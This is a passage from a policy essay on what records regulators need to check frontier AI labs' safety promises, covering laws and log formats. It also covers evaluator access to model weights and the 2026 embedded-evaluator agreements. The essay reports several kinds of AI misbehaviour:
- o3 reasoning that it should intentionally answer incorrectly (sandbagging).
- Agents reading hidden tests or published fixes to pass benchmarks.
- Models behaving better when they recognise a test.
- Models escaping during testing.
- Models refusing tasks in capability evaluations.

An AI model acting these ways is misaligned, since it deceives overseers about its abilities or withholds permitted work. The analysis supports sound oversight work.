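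A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that people familiar with the matter suggested another way the Act could apply, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support because it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from developing the most capable models, not only from selling or using them.

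Scannell's reading seems more natural for a model that its developer never releases, since Article 55 still relies on the definition that excludes such models. The Commission has a stronger case if the developer later releases the model, or if the incident also involved a model already on the market. A court may have to decide between the two readings.

The official's middle position creates a problem for evidence. If the Act begins to apply when a model escapes, it doesn't require the developer to keep records before then, yet the records that matter most are from the hours and weeks before the escape. The Code has a similar gap, because the ten-year retention period for the documentation form starts at the model's release, and so never starts for a model that isn't released.

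### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with unreleased models more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. By default, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and issue a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

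Nearly all of this is summary. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a lab redacts a paragraph about its 400 trials, it must keep the paragraph, but SB 53 sets no period for keeping the transcripts of those trials. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

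New York's legislature went much further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Replication is a demanding but usable standard, since an auditor can check a record by trying to repeat the test. The governor then negotiated amendments that follow California's approach and appear to have removed the replication requirement. The amended Act still allows redactions. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

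Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU has no equivalent annual audit for general-purpose models. Huxiu notes that Illinois names development among the activities that bring a company under the law, and that California counts the computing power used in retraining towards its threshold. In both states, though, the core disclosure duties begin with deployment, so the audits could become the main check on what happens before then. An auditor who starts work in 2028 will depend on whatever the developer has kept by that time, and a developer that waits for the first audit to learn what its auditor needs may not have kept it.

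These laws give state officials no power comparable to the Commission's power to enter a provider's systems and evaluate a model. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the wording of OpenAI's published framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as its first model with "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required additional safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken the state's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

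OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said proxy tests and the opinion of its internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

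Better records would have settled little of this. The first disagreement was about what the framework required, and no transcript can show what an ambiguous sentence means. If OpenAI's reading is right, the next question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. Transcripts of the proxy tests would help answer that, but they could settle it only if the framework had named the tests and the score that would trigger the safeguards. The Midas Project has the stronger argument in one respect. A company that writes its own rule and may interpret it after the release has a great deal of freedom, and a clear text published beforehand would remove much of it.

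### The federal framework

The federal government has its own arrangement, but the public cannot see what evidence it involves. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose the framework's details. It may well specify transcripts, settings and file types carefully, but regulators in Sacramento and Brussels cannot adopt a format they are not allowed to read. Labs may end up preparing similar evidence differently for each government.

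The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has used a more traditional method. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Such demands can be broad, but they come after an incident has happened.

The following table sets the public rules against the five parts of an evidence format, with a final row for the models they cover.

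| Part | What governments have fixed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The EU Code's documentation form and model reports, with at least five samples per evaluation; California's published summaries | Which logs and transcripts must support a report or summary |
| Encoding | The font, margins and length of written observations to the Commission | The layout and file type of logs and transcripts |
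| Authentication | A qualified signature on documents sent to the Commission | How to show that a record was genuine and complete before anyone signed it |
| Retention | Ten years for model documentation and safety records under the EU Code, and five for incident reports; five years for redacted information in California | Whether developers must keep every transcript |
| Access rights | Commission access up to employee level; rules for reading the Commission's file; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | How much access a particular case justifies; what the federal framework provides |
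| Models covered | Models on the EU market; some internal use in California | Whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing |

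## What must a log or an evaluation transcript contain?

None of these laws lists the fields of an evaluation transcript. Evaluators already have a working list, though, in Inspect, the open-source testing tool of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Whenever someone tests a model with Inspect, the software writes a file that describes the evaluation as a whole and holds a separate record of each trial. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for that file, defines well over a hundred fields. The ten kinds of information below matter most to someone checking whether a lab kept a promise. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

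| Field | Question it answers | What Inspect records |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Which model did the lab test? | The model's name, its settings, and any switch to a fallback model |
| System prompt | What standing instructions did the model have? | The instructions, as part of the message history |
| Tools and surrounding software | What could the model do, and which version of the code ran? | The agent program and its settings, the test environment, package versions and the code's revision number |
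| Token and time budgets | Did the model run out of room? | Limits on tokens, messages, time and cost, and the limit that stopped the trial, if any |
| Number of attempts | How many chances did the model get at each task? | The number of repeats and the rule for combining their scores |
| Full messages | What did the model do, step by step? | The conversation, including tool calls and their results, and the events of the trial |
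| Written reasoning | Why did it do that, as far as it wrote its reasons down? | Whatever reasoning the model's provider returns |
| Grader and its version | Who or what decided that a trial succeeded? | The grader's name and settings, its explanation, and later changes to the score |
| Errors | Did the model fail, or did the equipment? | Error messages, including those from trials that the software retried |
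| Excluded runs | Which trials does the score leave out? | The numbers of planned and completed trials, and who invalidated a trial and when |

### Entries that need care

A model's name is weak evidence of which model ran, because a lab can change the weights behind a name. *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from staff at the software company JFrog, therefore distinguishes the model a user requested from the one that answered. In its example, the model that answered is a version dated 1 July 2026. Even a dated name would not have settled that part of the October dispute. Inspect has no dedicated field for a hash of the weights, but an evaluator can add the hash to the general metadata.

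The software around the model can change a score a great deal. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an older language model, scored 63.7 on a well-known test of general knowledge in one testing program and 48.8 in another. Inspect records the revision number of the evaluator's code and whether the code had changes that were not saved as a new revision. If it did, the revision number does not fully identify the code that ran.

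Token budgets need similar care. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite research in which AI agents kept getting better at cyberattacks as evaluators multiplied the agents' token budgets. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with more money could achieve.

The test's designers, the agent software and the model's provider may each add instructions to the system prompt, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that this can make it difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that failed. An evaluator can turn on full recording, but can also turn off the detailed record of each trial. An agreement that required only "Inspect logs" would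 leave those choices to the lab.

A lab may also have good reasons to change a score or drop a trial, such as a bug in the grader. When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the file keeps the original value and can record the editor's name and reason. But people can also change a log without that function, and UK AISI explains how to load a log, edit it and write it back. If an evaluator retries an interrupted evaluation, Inspect writes a new file and leaves the old one in place, so a regulator should ask for every file with the same task number. Proving that nobody has altered or removed a file requires other methods, such as the hash lodged with an auditor.

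### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a lab promises to withhold any model that has more than a 20% chance of completing a certain attack, and its model completes the attack in 12% of attempts. If an attacker can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.88^5 ≈ 0.47.

The model is comfortably below the threshold when it gets one attempt and far above it when it gets five. Two attempts are enough to exceed it, since 1 − 0.88^2 ≈ 0.23. A record that gives a success rate but omits the number of attempts can't show whether the lab complied. The promise also has to specify how many attempts count, or the lab can choose the number after seeing the results.

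The right measure depends on the danger. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so even five attempts may be too few for a realistic test. A company that wants an agent to serve its customers cares more about reliability, which Kirgis and colleagues measure with pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed. For the model in the example, that would be 0.12^5, or about 1 in 40,000. Inspect's file records the rule used to combine attempts, so a reader can tell these measures apart.

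The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false when a test contains many tasks. If a model always solves 12 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 88, its success rate is again 12%, but five attempts at each task don't raise it. To distinguish the two cases, a reader needs to know which attempts belong to which task. Inspect records a task number and an attempt number for each trial.

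The 400 trials in the October dispute raise the same question. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 40 hacking challenges and ten runs of each, also 400 trials in total. If the lab had used that design, its 24 successes could have come from as few as three challenges or as many as 24. The success rate per trial would be 6% either way, but the share of challenges that the model solved at least once could be anywhere from 7.5% to 60%. The lab would still have complied, because its promise was about trials. If the promise had been about challenges, the same summary report would not have shown whether the lab had complied.

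### When transcripts overturn the score

Full transcripts can show that a correctly calculated score is misleading. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent must help simulated airline customers while following the airline's policy. They used AI judges to look for trials that the benchmark had graded wrongly, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed: nine had an official answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The method may explain part of this rise, because the researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, where they were more likely to find flaws that lowered scores than flaws that raised them.

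Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier UK AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks by entering the refusal in the tool meant for submitting answers. A grader that checks only the final answer counts such a trial as a failure. This is a serious mistake in a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task, and someone may later get around the refusal.

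Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem in their hacking tests, where some agents called key steps too dangerous and stopped. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught only a few of the refusals because models phrased them differently. A lab that kept only the keyword matches, instead of the messages, would have lost most of the evidence.

Other audits have found scores that were too high. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 over 960 runs, 494 of which passed. The audit flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 69.7% of Kimi-k2.6's as misleading. Elsewhere in the study, agents could find a published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair, or read tests that should have been hidden from them, and neither shortcut would be visible from the final answer alone.

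Most of this evidence comes from public benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often labs' private safety tests go wrong. It does suggest that a regulator should hesitate to accept a score without the transcripts. Summaries may not be enough. Mohl and colleagues cite an auditing tool that found 83.3% of the flaws in one benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them, but did not consistently improve on another benchmark where only summaries were available.

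They also calculate roughly how many transcripts human reviewers need to read. Reviewers who spot 80% of the flaws in front of them would have to read about 75 transcripts and find no examples of a given flaw to rule out, with reasonable confidence, that it appears in 5% or more of a benchmark's transcripts. At the same detection rate, a reviewer who read only the EU Code's minimum of five samples would miss a flaw present in 5% of the transcripts about 82% of the time (0.96^5).

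Seventy-five transcripts may be more than anyone can read, since a single task can now use between 100 million and a billion tokens. AI scanners can help, but Mohl and colleagues found that the scanners' performance varied substantially between benchmarks, types of flaw and models. An auditor will probably have to scan the transcripts automatically and read a smaller sample closely, and will need the full files for both.

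### Logs of agents in use

A log of an agent at work has no official answer or score, so its main purpose is to establish what the agent did, for whom and with whose permission. Zhao gives an illustrative record of an agent sending an email for a firm. It contains:

- the agent's version and the user it was working for
- the tool it used, with the recipient's address and a hash of the attachment
- the permission that covered the action
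- the exact time and a number that links the entry to other systems' records

In this example, the firm's authorization server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail system logged its delivery a second later. For another email, the agent logged only that someone had clicked to confirm in its own chat window, and the authorization server had no matching permission. Without a permission field in the log, the two emails would have looked equally proper.

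A log should record the details of an action as well as its name. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on agent authorization requires seven audit fields, including the action the agent requested, but doesn't require details such as the recipient. If an entry records only that an agent sent an email, a reader can't tell whether it went to a client or a newspaper.

*Agentic process evidence* requires the name and version of the agent software and a time for every event, which OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack lacked. But it leaves the model's name and the identity of the session that started the current one optional. Both should probably be required for frontier agents, since an investigator may have to trace a harmful instruction through many agents. A log should also record the system prompt and safety filters in force, because a developer can change either without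 changing the model.

### What the available standards leave out

Two draft standards on logging are well advanced. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. A catalogue entry for an earlier draft of 24970, ISO/IEC (2025), forecast its European publication for June 2027.

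Both logging standards support Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems and starts to apply in December 2027. They mainly cover systems already in use. Neither was written for a lab testing an unreleased model's hacking ability, so they are unlikely to specify how many attempts or which grader a transcript must record.

The US standards agency, NIST, has published two relevant drafts, both voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, deals with automated benchmarks, so it leaves out important evidence such as experts' attempts to get past a model's safeguards. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers what developers tell the public. NIST took comments on that draft until 16 September and said the next version might be the final one.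 Zhao notes that the draft covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it would not capture the tools and software around an agent.

International guidance has a similar gap. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and adversarial tests of safeguards, which are two of the most informative kinds of test for a frontier model. It refers readers to NIST and METR for more on agents.

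STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard, comes much closer to what a regulator would need. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It asks a developer to state:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during testing
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results
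- how the grader worked and whether anyone compared it with other graders
- which results would have changed the developer's conclusion
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

Inspect's file alone cannot supply the last two items, because they concern what people at the lab did with the results. Both could matter a great deal in a dispute about whether a lab took its tests seriously. When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM has the developer give them to an independent body, which adds a statement to the report. But version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and its criteria are for the quality of the report, not of the test. It calls for one example question and response, so a lab could follow it fully without keeping its transcripts.

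The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has gone further on encoding. Its shared schema, presented by Batzner and colleagues, puts results from different testing programs into one machine-readable layout, and Inspect logs can be converted to it automatically. It also records whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. The schema accepts incomplete records because most existing results are incomplete. Across 31 evaluation formats, an average of only 23% of records gave the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is) and 27% named the service that ran the model.

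Leaving fields optional makes sense for a research database but not for compliance, where a lab is creating new records and can fill in every field. According to the field lists in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the schema requires the evaluation's name but not the time it took place. A lab that has promised to test before release must record that time. Batzner and colleagues add that the schema only partly supports tests with several agents, and that labs may omit the settings of their proprietary models.

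None of these documents covers all ten fields in the table for a frontier agent. But an agreement could get most of what it needs by combining Inspect's file for each trial, with full recording turned on, and STREAM's questions for the report that interprets those files.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a complete and genuine transcript can mislead if the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. Small clues can reveal a test to the model. Dubois and colleagues report that in AgentHarm, a set of tests for harmful behaviour, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", and that researchers noticed this only later. This is a good reason to keep error messages and tool results in full, so that an auditor can search them for clues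 the testers missed.

Some models have written about doing badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered this, so only the written reasoning showed that it had.

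Written reasoning is much less useful when it contains nothing suspicious. A model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, and training can teach it to produce harmless-looking reasoning. Auditors may therefore be unable to tell from transcripts whether a model always behaves well or does so only during tests.

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines low scores more than high ones. A model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so, provided the transcript shows that it did not cheat. A model that fails may have been unable or unwilling to break in. This is awkward for labs, because those that promise to withhold dangerous models usually need a low score before they can release a model.

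An evidence format can't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently, but it can make this easier to investigate. It could require the lab to report any sign that the model recognised the test, and to repeat some trials with the obvious clues removed. A large change in the results would be a warning, although an unchanged score might only mean that the model had recognised the test from other clues. Test results can also be compared with logs from real use, but only after the lab has released the model. If agents break rules more often with customers than they did in testing, the tests were probably unrepresentative.

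## How much access to weights and systems is enough?

An outsider who can run a model and look inside it does not have to rely on transcripts to find out whether the model recognised a test. The outsider can also run tests beyond those the lab chose to run and document. For example, in the October dispute, a regulator could allow the model a hundred steps per trial instead of fifty and see whether the success rate rose above 6%.

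Like a rerun by the lab, such a test would show little about what the lab had done by March. The regulator would also need to keep records of the test. If it reports a success rate of 15%, the lab will want the transcripts, the settings and the hash of the weights, for the same reasons that the regulator wanted the lab's.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has. Model access and disclosure together form a rough scale of six levels.

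### From queries to staff interviews

At the lowest level of access, which researchers call black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers, as any customer can. This is enough to test a claim that the public product refuses to write attack code, since a single working answer contradicts it. But it can't test a claim that the model is unable to write such code, because a refusal may come from a filter in front of the model. In 2024, Stephen Casper, a co-author of the taxonomy, and other colleagues argued that queries alone are unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards). Charnock and colleagues add that no sample of queries can efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs.

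In the next step, the developer removes the safeguards by disabling its filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which isn't trained to refuse requests. Evaluators need this step to check the lab's promise about breaking into networks, because the promise concerns what the model can do, even if the released version would refuse. But the helpful-only version has different weights from the released one, so the evaluator's records must identify both. Testing without safeguards also can't measure how well the safeguards work.

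A third step adds the model's raw reasoning and its output probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next token. The reasoning helps an evaluator distinguish a model that could not do a task from one that refused or held back. An evaluator who can also edit the reasoning can run experiments that are impossible with transcripts alone. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, describes one such experiment it ran with OpenAI. When the researchers removed o3's remarks about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary testing therefore probably made the model look better behaved than it would be in real use.

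Output probabilities help with rare events. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000). With output probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. If the answer has three tokens, the sum might be

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

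This works for one particular wording, but it helps much less with a network attack, which a model could carry out in countless ways over hundreds of steps.

Fine-tuning, the fourth step, means training the model further on data that the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that the model conceals or that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It is also the obvious way to test claims that customers cannot train the safeguards away. But a high score after fine-tuning can be hard to interpret, because the evaluator may have taught the model something new.

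At the fifth step, the evaluator can examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. These may show that a model recognised a test even when it wrote nothing about it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, which found written signs of this recognition 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs 6.5% of the time. If those rates held for the lab's 400 trials, someone reading the transcripts would find about three affected trials and miss about 26 more. A different Anthropic tool, which translates internal activity into text, found unwritten signs 16% of the time. The estimates depend on the method, so they are better evidence that unwritten recognition happens than of how often it happens.

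Anthropic's researchers used a technique called steering to suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising tests in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Some of the increase might come from steering damaging the model in general, so an evaluator would want to suppress unrelated patterns too and compare the results.

The last step adds access to the lab's training data, internal logs, incident records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Evaluators need this access to check a lab's claim that it ran its trials before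 release or that its staff acted on a warning. Even with this access, they may not know whether the lab has shown them everything.

### Enough for which claim?

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. Level 1 includes raw reasoning and queries with the safeguards off. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. Level 3 adds full access to activations, along with details of the training data and the developer's complete internal reports and transcripts. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and they match the levels to three of the Code's phrases: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading, and they acknowledge the Code leaves room for others.

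The levels are better suited to assessing a model's dangers than to checking whether a lab kept a promise. The lab's 400 transcripts would settle much of the October dispute, but an evaluator with Level 2 access could retrain the model and still have no right to read them. Charnock and colleagues say that companies can mix the levels, and an evidence format probably should too. Full records and modest access to the model would be enough to check a promise to run certain tests. Even perfect records would not be enough to check a claim that a model is not hiding its abilities, because the evaluator would also need to fine-tune the model or examine its activations.

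Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to design new tests or repair ones that fail. If access lasts longer, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the evaluators end up testing a version it never releases.

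Apollo Research proposes that if a company's own testers used some kind of access, outside evaluators should get its equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule would keep up with new methods because it doesn't require listing every technique in advance. Apollo has a stake in the answer, since its work depends on access. A lab could also reduce the access it owes outsiders by testing less thoroughly itself, so the rule would work better alongside a fixed minimum.

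### What developers stand to lose

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole product, but more limited access also carries risks for developers. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) could help someone reconstruct more of it. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several labs could unintentionally reveal one lab's methods to another.

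Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public models and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The incidents support the developers' case for keeping sensitive material on their own machines.

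There are practical ways to reduce each of these risks, though none removes it entirely.

| Developer's worry | How to reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Evaluators run the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers | The model's outputs can still reveal parts of its design |
| Trade secrets | Named, screened reviewers read documents in a room on site and take no copies | Reviewers remember what they read |
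| Users' privacy | Evaluators search logs without exporting them, and see only what their task requires | A conversation can identify someone without naming them |
| Staff time | One liaison handles requests under standard terms | Building secure systems still takes skilled staff |

The interface matters most because it lets a company grant even Level 3 access without handing over a copy of the weights. A secure enclave, which is an isolated computing environment, goes further by letting evaluators test a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other. But Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

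Some protections make an evaluator less independent. An audit trail that records every file an evaluator opens may help catch a leak, but it also shows the lab what the evaluator suspects. The EU's implementing regulation addresses this by letting the Commission have such logging switched off. Screening that keeps out people with ties to a competitor can also keep out critics.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is clearly achievable for today's companies. That seems right for the risk of stolen weights. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator's report is useful to the public only if it discloses something. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

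### The agreements of autumn 2026

Evaluators already had some deep access before the autumn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Under the newer agreements, evaluators work inside the companies.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's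 own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols, under which assessors publish independently but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor has a different task.

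| Agreement | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff examine models, safety practices and risk management | No veto; redactions only in preset categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months on whether models try to undermine human control | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, probably followed by a test of its monitors | OpenAI's common protocols |
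| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to a handful of models | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that pledge. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab taking part in the pilot, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is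 not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what access the assessors lacked.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation for anyone checking compliance. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the Hugging Face attack came from models still being tested. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn only about released models.

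Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about what staff say. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one engineer's careless remark, and if OpenAI does attest to what an employee said, it becomes answerable for it. The rule also gives OpenAI some control over which employee statements Apollo can publish, which could matter a great deal because much of what staff knew and decided may never have been logged.

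OpenAI has given Apollo four definite claims to check, one of which is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One documented attempt would contradict that claim, but supporting it would require complete monitoring records.

Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

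All this access is voluntary, so a company can refuse it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, even though the two had worked together before.

### More access, more redactions

The first major result from inside Anthropic shows what deep access can produce and how little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not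 have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't fully check that judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. It could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the preset categories it announced in October. METR had begun work two months before that announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. METR did publish a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

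The opposite happened with a lighter review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. Two cases prove little, but it makes sense that a company will want to cut more when an evaluator has seen more of its secrets. An agreement on access that leaves publication for later may therefore settle less than it appears to.

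The deeper access affected what METR could conclude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But after reading a private version of the risk report and seeing extensive internal data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to know that, since a developer's duties may depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

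One partial remedy is for someone who has read the whole document to assess the redactions, though readers still have to trust that reviewer. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, judging both the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them.

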